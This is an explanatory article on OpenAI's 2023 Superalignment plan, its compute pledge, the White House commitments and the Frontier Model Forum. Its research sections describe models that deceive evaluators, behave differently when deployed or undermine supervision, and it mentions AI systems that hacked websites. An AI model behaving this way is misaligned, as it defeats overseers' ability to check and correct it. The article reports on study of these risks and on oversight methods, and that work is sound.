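# OpenAI, July to September 2023: Superalignment and voluntary commitments

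## OpenAI in the summer of 2023

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Between July and September 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, helped found an industry body and began recruiting outside testers for its models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, also began investigating the company. OpenAI chose most of these obligations and wrote some of them itself, but it could not refuse the FTC's demand for information.

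### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which capped how much investors and employees could make. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. This cap would matter only if the company became extremely valuable, which OpenAI said would happen if it succeeded.

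The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, the largest backer, invested in 2019, in 2021 and again in January 2023, when it agreed to a multiyear, multibillion-dollar deal that also supplied supercomputers. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), stressed that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, called the company "largely beholden to Microsoft", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers to build its models, but its directors owed Microsoft no legal duty.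 Fortune (2023) pointed out this lack of a legal duty when the directors dismissed Altman that November, though he returned within days.

This structure lasted until October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. At the time of the change, it held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The change also removed the cap on profits. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped them, and this was true until OpenAI replaced those commitments after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

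In mid-2023 OpenAI's business depended on two recent releases. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had around 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023). It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict the next likely word and builds a reply by doing so repeatedly. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, to paying subscribers and to developers who wanted to use it in their own products. The chief weakness of these models, as Altman explained to the senators, is that the most likely words are sometimes inaccurate, so a model can write false statements as fluently as true ones.

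### Terms that recur in the promises

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a model that has learned that readers like clear results might invent one when a doctor asks it to summarise a clinical trial. The model would be misaligned even if the summary were well written.

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips called GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. It was scarce in 2023. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI would love people to use ChatGPT less, "because we don't have enough GPUs". A chip that is answering a customer cannot run a safety experiment at the same time, so a company that promises compute to safety research is giving up other uses of it.

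Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. For example, a model might write two letters declining a wedding invitation, and a person picks the better one. Developers train a second model on many thousands of these choices to predict which reply people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its replies score well with the second. The method depends on the person being able to judge the outputs, as almost anyone can with a short letter. Very few people can tell whether ten thousand lines of code contain a flaw.

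A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best now in use. The 2023 documents used the term more narrowly, only for models more capable than existing ones. They therefore excluded GPT-4, which was already on the market, but would have covered a more capable successor.

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A chemist might ask a model for a nerve agent recipe, get a refusal, and then ask again while posing as a novelist or a safety inspector, noting which version works. OpenAI brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release, on topics including disinformation and weapons, during more than six months of evaluation and improvement. A separate group, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary check of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. Altman reported that the finished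 GPT-4 refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time, a figure that comes from the company itself. Even a small failure rate matters for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. If the rate were just under 1%, nearly 10,000 out of a million such requests would get through.

### The first alignment team

OpenAI already had an alignment team before the summer of 2023, led by the researcher Jan Leike. He and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out its programme in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). The programme had three lines of work, each meant to take over where the previous one would stop working.

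They started with RLHF, which had produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger without such training. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. The three researchers conceded that InstructGPT still sometimes ignored simple instructions, gave biased answers or said false things. They did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. They wrote that as models take on work people cannot easily check, a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

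So the team also trained models to help the evaluators, an approach now usually called scalable oversight. A person who has not read a novel will struggle to judge a summary of it, but can do better with a summary of each chapter, so the team trained a model to write those. Another model looked up quotations and links so that people could check factual claims. In another experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who saw them found 50% more flaws on average than people who did not. The criticisms also helped when humans had deliberately made the summaries plausible but wrong.

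The most ambitious line of research was to have AI do the alignment research. Leike and his colleagues knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable the models became, and thought finding one was probably very hard. They proposed to build a system that could make progress on the problem faster than people, and to let human researchers move gradually from doing the research to reviewing it. The plan depended on two assumptions: that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, and that a system with human-level skill in this one field would be easier to align than a general-purpose one.

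They acknowledged ways that either might fail. An AI assistant with a subtle bias could pass it on to every evaluation it helped with. The least capable model that could help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case OpenAI would need an aligned AI before it could find out how to align one. They also admitted that OpenAI had invested too little in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and in robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions.

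The July 2023 plan grew out of this third line. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike said most of the old team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

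### Washington in May 2023

No federal statute in the United States set safety requirements for AI models in 2023, and politicians had begun to see this as a problem. On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in to tell them that they had a fundamental responsibility to make their products safe before release. According to the White House (2023), the talks covered openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and their security against attack. The executives agreed that day only to keep talking, but the July commitments addressed all three subjects.

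Twelve days later Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Altman asked for regulation and suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for rules.

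The witnesses disagreed about what the rules should be. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest requirements for the riskiest uses. Marcus wanted a dedicated agency, and he wanted independent scientists to have access to models before release. He summed up the companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and asked why anyone should, given the money involved.

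Durbin doubted that Congress could move fast enough, since the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), saw no immediate sign of sweeping legislation of the kind European lawmakers were preparing. Blumenthal told the industry it did not have to wait for Congress and said he hoped for voluntary action, some of which came within ten weeks.

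Older laws still applied to AI companies, and the FTC intended to use them, but not everyone in Congress approved. The Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published a September 11 letter to the agency's chair objecting that the FTC seemed set on policing AI without explicit congressional authority.

### The events in order

- July 5: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and pledges 20% of the compute it has secured to date.
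- July 13: *The Washington Post* reveals the FTC's demand for information from OpenAI.
- July 21: Seven companies, including OpenAI, make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- July 26: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
- September 12: Eight more companies join the White House commitments.
- September 19: OpenAI invites outside experts to apply to its Red Teaming Network.
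- September 20: OpenAI announces DALL·E 3, which makes images from written descriptions.
- October 3: OpenAI publishes DALL·E 3's system card, its account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards.
- October 19: DALL·E 3 reaches paying ChatGPT customers.

The press reported the FTC's demand on July 13, but the agency had sent it earlier. OpenAI announced DALL·E 3 on Wednesday, September 20. Some copies of the Reuters story by Shah (2023), *OpenAI unveils Dall-E 3, latest version of its text-to-image tool*, are dated September 21, but the text places the announcement on Wednesday. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new DALL-E 3 AI image generator* (2023) also appeared on September 20.

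### Who can check, and what follows

OpenAI's promise of compute was a public commitment to itself. No outsider had a right to see how the company allocated its chips, so only its staff and directors could tell whether it was keeping the promise. The board could in principle have acted on a breach, because it controlled the company and had a legal duty to the mission. If the board did not act, OpenAI still risked embarrassment and the loss of researchers who had joined because of the pledge.

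OpenAI made its commitments to the White House alongside its main competitors, which makes them more awkward to break, but no statute enforced them. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The public can easily check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but hardly anyone outside the company can see how well it guards the model against theft. If a company breaks a commitment, officials can criticise it or press for a law, and in September the White House (2023) was already describing the commitments as a "bridge to government action". The FTC might conceivably treat a broken promise as deception, as it has done with privacy policies, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead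 consumers about something that mattered to them.

The FTC's demand to OpenAI was a civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory request for documents and answers that the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) puts in the same class as a subpoena. FTC staff check the response, and if a company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to do so. The public ordinarily doesn't see any of this process. People learned what the FTC had asked OpenAI only because somebody leaked the document, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*.

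The demand was legally binding, but it only required OpenAI to hand over information, not to make anything safer. To force safety changes, the FTC would first have to allege a breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and then win the case or settle it. Another law firm, Mintz (2023), thought that fines or a consent decree (a settlement with binding terms) might follow.

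## The Superalignment team and the pledge of 20% of compute

On July 5, 2023, Leike and Sutskever announced that OpenAI would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than people, well beyond AGI. They did not know how fast the technology would develop, so they chose to prepare for the harder case of aligning superintelligence rather than AGI. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

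### The argument for an automated researcher

Leike and Sutskever argued that the methods behind ChatGPT would not scale to superintelligence. RLHF works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and they argued that people won't be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Leike gave the example of a model that writes code and gets a lower score for every bug its reviewers find. The model might learn to avoid all bugs or only those that people notice, and both lessons fit the training data equally well.

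In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever named two other assumptions that might fail. Models that behave well in training might behave differently in use, and a capable enough model might detect and undermine human supervision.

Nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, and Leike told Wiblin that people alive today might not be able to figure it out. He thought it would be much easier to align a system about as smart as the best human alignment researchers. That system could work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one, with people checking the results at each stage. OpenAI could run as many copies of the automated researcher as it had chips for, which is the main reason the plan needed so much compute.

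Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he expected AI to take over research one type of task at a time, and that it would have to take over nearly all of them to make a large difference. If people still do 1% of the work, a team can get through at most 100 times as much as before. Leike thought the rest of the industry would automate routine work such as running experiments. His team would concentrate on vaguer tasks, such as deciding which experiments would help with alignment. Wiblin thought many people had read the announcement as a plan to build a very good machine-learning researcher. Leike told him this was not the team's job. He assumed somebody would build one anyway, and saw his job as making it trustworthy enough to use.

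### Training, validation and stress tests

The plan had three steps, beginning with a training method that would still work when people could not judge the outputs without help. One part of this was scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate other AI. For example, if a second model points to a suspicious line of code, the reviewer only has to check that line. Leike was optimistic partly because he shared his earlier team's assumption that checking work is easier than producing it, just as most people can pick a good smartphone but could not build one. The other part was generalisation, or whether a model trained on problems that people can judge will also behave well on problems they can't.

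An AI assistant is only useful for this if it reports the flaws it can detect. Leike proposed measuring whether it does with what he called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers add a subtle bug to a piece of code, so they know which version is worse. They train one copy of a model to pick out the flawed version and ask another copy to describe any problems it finds. Suppose the first copy picks correctly 90% of the time, but the second mentions the bug only 60% of the time. This would show that the model can detect problems it isn't reporting.

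Filan worried that the process might produce criticisms that merely sound right to people, and that each round of training would make this worse. Leike agreed this was a real concern. He wanted to test for it by training a model to deceive and checking whether the oversight methods caught it.

The second step was to validate the trained model with tests kept out of its training, because a model trained on a test can learn to pass it without being aligned. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responded to. One neuron responded to things connected with Canada. Leike admitted that the explanations were not very good on average, and he thought it might be possible to align a model without understanding its internals at all.

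Finally, the team would stress-test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and checking that its methods detected them. The misbehaviour could be harmless, and Leike suggested a model that secretly tries to run code that does nothing. If the tests missed that, there would be little reason to trust them to detect more dangerous behaviour.

Leike and Sutskever also said that to count the problem as solved, OpenAI would have to convince the machine-learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. They didn't specify any measurement or say whose agreement would be enough, and Leike told Filan that experts disagreed about even the most promising research directions. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, he and Sutskever hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

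### Can anyone trust the researcher?

Filan raised an obvious difficulty with using an AI to do alignment research. It has to be clever and creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, which sounds like exactly the kind of system that people worry about. He asked what would be left for the AI to solve if OpenAI already knew how to align it.

Leike answered that the problem of superintelligence would remain, and he expected it to need very different methods, perhaps including mathematical guarantees. He also thought the first automated researcher could do without long-term goals. People could give it small jobs, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and then combine the results. Filan found this hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the work, since deciding what to do next is a large part of research. Leike replied that people could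 describe the larger goal in the instructions and reward suggestions that looked good at the time, without waiting years to see how they turned out. He said this might make the system less capable, but it only had to be useful to OpenAI, not compete for customers.

This would probably make the first system safer, but it still depends on people recognising good suggestions. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that fake research has sometimes fooled scientists for decades, and that a misaligned system could recommend techniques that gave it or its successors more power. He was more worried about measuring alignment than about improving it, because he didn't think anyone would want to deploy a system they knew was trying to take over. The plan therefore relied heavily on validation, for which OpenAI had only early tools.

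A model that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more capable. Leike answered that alignment work could continue during the months it takes to train a new large model, and that the same help would benefit alignment more because it is the smaller field. But if AI does most of the research, the speed of each field will depend largely on how much compute it gets. A company that gave nearly all of its compute to capabilities would lose the advantage Leike described.

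That July, The Information published an opinion piece by the entrepreneur Liron Shapira under the headline "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". Leike told Wiblin that if models became very powerful while alignment lagged behind, the leading companies should get together, put more resources into alignment and slow their work on capabilities. It was uncertain whether they would do so, and the July announcement set no conditions for a pause. Leike pointed out that OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse to release a model even when there was a commercial reason to release it. Four months later the board tried to remove Altman, but the staff rebelled and he returned within days.

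### An experiment with weak supervisors

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an experiment on the generalisation part of the plan. A superintelligence would be more capable than the people supervising it. Researchers could not test such supervision directly, so they used a small model in place of the people.

The researchers first trained the small model on questions with known answers. It then answered a new set of questions, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

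GPT-4 usually did better than the GPT-2-level model that supervised it, but simple training left it well short of its full ability. When the researchers changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the supervisor's, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They suspected that a strong model already has a lot of knowledge about a task, so the supervisor mainly has to draw it out.

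This was encouraging, but the experiment measured whether a model gave correct answers. It did not involve a model that was trying to mislead its supervisor, the case Leike worried about most.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found limits to the approach, deriving mathematical bounds on how well the stronger model can do. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Both requirements matter for superintelligence, because people may be wrong about the hardest questions and overconfident. If training goes on too long, the strong model also starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The 2023 researchers did not expect their method to work alone, and saw it as a complement to scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervisor.

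### What the 20% covered

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", and Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources.

Leike told Wiblin that the 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had already ordered. Chips ordered later would not count, so the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Leike tweeted that it was "not a small amount", as AIwire reported, and told Wiblin that it was far more than three times OpenAI's previous investment in alignment.

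Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and its total compute then tripled every year. Over four years the company would have 4,000 units. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20 units a year, or 80 over the four years, which is 2% of the total. The wording could also mean 20 units for the whole four years, which is 0.5%.

| Year | Company's compute (units) | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
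|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

Reading the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute gives 800 units in this example. The two narrower readings give 80 and 20.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that the team did not know which reading was right either, and that OpenAI never gave it a clear way to calculate the 20%. The pledge might even have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth, in which case OpenAI could have waited until mid-2026 to provide most of what it had promised.

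It was also unclear who would get the compute. Leike told Wiblin that it was for solving the problem and would not necessarily go to his team. For example, his team might develop a method and another team might use most of the compute to scale it up. This gave OpenAI some room to count other teams' work toward the pledge, although the announcement treated safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT as separate. OpenAI did not promise to report publicly how it used the compute.

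### The end of the team

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Days later, Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources said management routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

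Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, which left the team without its only member with enough influence to argue for compute. Another source said the team had struggled to get compute from the beginning.

All of these people spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. But Leike gave a similar account under his own name, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than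 theoretical work about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quoted do not mention compute.

There is therefore strong evidence that the team itself did not get the compute. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as worded, since the four years had barely begun and other teams' work might have counted. However, OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's story by saying that it was using the compute for alignment elsewhere, which would have been an easy answer if true.

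Some people outside the company thought the reorganisation might help. Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several AI safety experts saw a separate team as part of the problem, because it could set safety researchers against everyone else. He also wrote that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. OpenAI set up a safety committee to advise the board, but its members were Altman and three other directors.

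### Testimony in 2026

OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams came up again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in Oakland. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate team preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She said it would be hard to achieve the company's mission without these teams' work. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on her testimony, said that both her team and Superalignment ended in late 2024. That date is wrong for Superalignment, because Kahn had already reported its end in May 2024.

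Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision", and did not blame a lack of compute, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He then started another company, Safe Superintelligence.

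OpenAI's side called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on its board, to testify. He said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after the Superalignment team ended. The 200 also included people who built safeguards for current models and investigated misuse, so the figure isn't comparable to Superalignment's 25.

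On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

### A new date for the automated researcher

The four years that Leike and Sutskever gave themselves run until July 2027. OpenAI still wants to automate research but now has a different target. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, predicted on a 2025 livestream that OpenAI would have AI as good as a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. Its system could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving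 AI*.

The new target date, March 2028, is eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline for solving superintelligence alignment, with an automated researcher doing much of the work. The new target is also for AI research in general. Leike had told Wiblin that building a good machine-learning researcher would not particularly help alignment, because the hard part was being able to trust it.

People still do much more of the work than Leike's figure of 99% automation would leave them. OpenAI said its staff set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely handed high-level planning to the agents.

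Pachocki nevertheless expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within the next few years. In a September 2026 essay, which a user posted to OpenAI's forum under the title *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, he called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He wrote that OpenAI would keep working on alignment and would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he believed broader measures were also needed.

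## Voluntary commitments, an industry forum and a legal demand

Sixteen days after announcing the Superalignment team, OpenAI made eight more promises at the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft made the same ones. The White House grouped them under safety, security and trust in its fact sheet, which is copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

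### The eight commitments

On safety, the companies promised to red-team every major public release of a model within the commitments' scope, partly with independent experts. The full text, which OpenAI posted, lists the risks to test for: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. Anyone can check whether a company reports using outside testers, but the commitment sets no minimum amount of testing and allows a company to release a model even after finding a serious problem.

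They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They made a firmer promise to establish or join a body that develops shared safety standards, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has joined one.

The security commitments begin with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. The companies promised to limit access to employees who need it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders can verify almost none of this, and a full description of the defences would help thieves. Outsiders can much more easily check whether a company rewards people who report weaknesses in its AI systems, as all seven also promised, because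 a bounty scheme only works if people know about it.

Under the heading of trust, the companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or data about their origin, and to build tools that can tell whether their own system made a given piece of content. The mark has to identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Outsiders can test a mark by cropping a generated image and checking whether the mark survives, but the text does not define how robust it must be. The companies also promised a public report on each significant new model in scope, covering its limitations, its safety tests and its effects on matters such as bias. They may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

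The remaining two commitments are mostly aims. The companies would prioritise research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and would build AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer. They also committed "generally" to protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. Almost any large AI company could cite some work it had done in these areas.

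### What the wording left open

Where one of the voluntary commitments mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, DALL·E 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each later release. Suppose one company releases a model far better than GPT-4, and a competitor follows with one that is slightly worse but still well ahead of GPT-4. The commitments cover both models if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, but only the first if it moves with each release.

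The White House changed this test when eight more companies signed in September, as Wang, Huang and colleagues noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The new wording covered any model more powerful than the same company's best, so a company could no longer avoid the commitments by trailing its competitors. A company could still release a cheaper, weaker model without red-teaming it or publishing a report.

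In the other clause, the companies say they "intend" to keep their promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. The European Union has since passed a binding AI Act, for example, and a company might argue that this released it from some of the promises it made in Washington.

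Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, presented the commitments as groundwork for legislation. She said that governments were considering new laws for highly capable AI and that the companies were contributing "specific and concrete practices to that ongoing discussion". Her argument has some merit, because the commitments describe the testing of models as an open area of scientific inquiry, and a legislature that fixed a method in 2023 might well have chosen a poor one.

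Caitriona Fitzgerald is deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns for privacy. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), she argued that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and that Congress and regulators had to set enforceable rules. Her objection does not really contradict Makanju's argument, but it becomes much stronger if the laws are never passed.

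### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, the kind of body they had just promised to establish or join. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the forum would advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support uses of AI such as early cancer detection. Its plans for the first year included a public library of tests for frontier models and secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks.

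Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". No company could literally meet this definition, because a model it has already deployed is an existing model. In practice the founders had to judge which companies were close enough to the frontier and took safety seriously. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

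On the day the Forum launched, Confino (2023) wrote in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that it "may be the first true A.I. lobby". The founders called it an industry body, but they also wanted it to contribute to government work on AI, including the G7's. It could have considerable influence without asking legislators for anything. Most governments had little experience testing frontier models in 2023, so they were likely to borrow from standards the companies had written.

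In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. The four companies and several philanthropic partners also announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) describes the fund as an important part of fulfilling the companies' promise to help outsiders find and report weaknesses. That is a generous reading, since they had specifically promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who find faults in their systems. Better tests would still be useful, but the announcement did not offer researchers access to unreleased models.

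The Forum also published a shared definition of red teaming with case studies, and began designing a process for companies to tell each other about vulnerabilities. In 2024, after companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt safety frameworks, it issued technical reports on how to put such frameworks into practice. Wang and colleagues credited seven companies with belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely because of their Forum membership. Their definition requires such a body to restrict who can join and what members do with the information, so the public cannot see how much members share.

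### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024, using only what each had published by the end of that year. Two researchers answered every question separately. They disagreed about a quarter of the time, often because the commitments were vague, and the whole group then decided the score.

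OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 100% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of weaknesses | 100% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 64% |
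| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% |
| Helping with society's challenges | 67% | 35% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, whose score is 0% in the introduction and 100% in the table of scores. The high average for marking content is a little misleading, because half the companies did not make audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

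OpenAI lost points on insider threats, on helping the public understand AI, and on reporting the limitations and appropriate uses of its flagship model. It also did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which went only to Google and Inflection.

A company's score is too low if it kept a promise without publishing evidence. OpenAI's score may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues did not use press reports and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company had also done something contrary to it. OpenAI therefore got the point for advancing safety research even though it had disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, amid reports that it had withheld the promised compute. The effect of the commitments is also hard to judge, since OpenAI had already brought in outside red-teamers for GPT-4 before it signed them.

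Forum members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may not have caused much of this difference, because its members included the leading AI developers, which had more reason than a company like Salesforce to publish documents about frontier models.

### Promises under a new president

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that placed some binding requirements on AI developers. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues found that nobody had undone the voluntary commitments. By their own terms, the commitments still apply wherever regulation has not replaced them. The administration that secured them is no longer in office, and it never set up a way to monitor them.

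On September 29, 2026, Trump announced another voluntary accord, which Brockman signed for OpenAI. The other signers included the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor who would assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. The auditor is an improvement on 2023, when the companies promised no outside check on whether they kept their commitments. But the steps Rugaber and colleagues describe do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

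Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, especially after several companies had disclosed that their AI systems had hacked websites. The signers accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, roughly the position Makanju had taken three years earlier.

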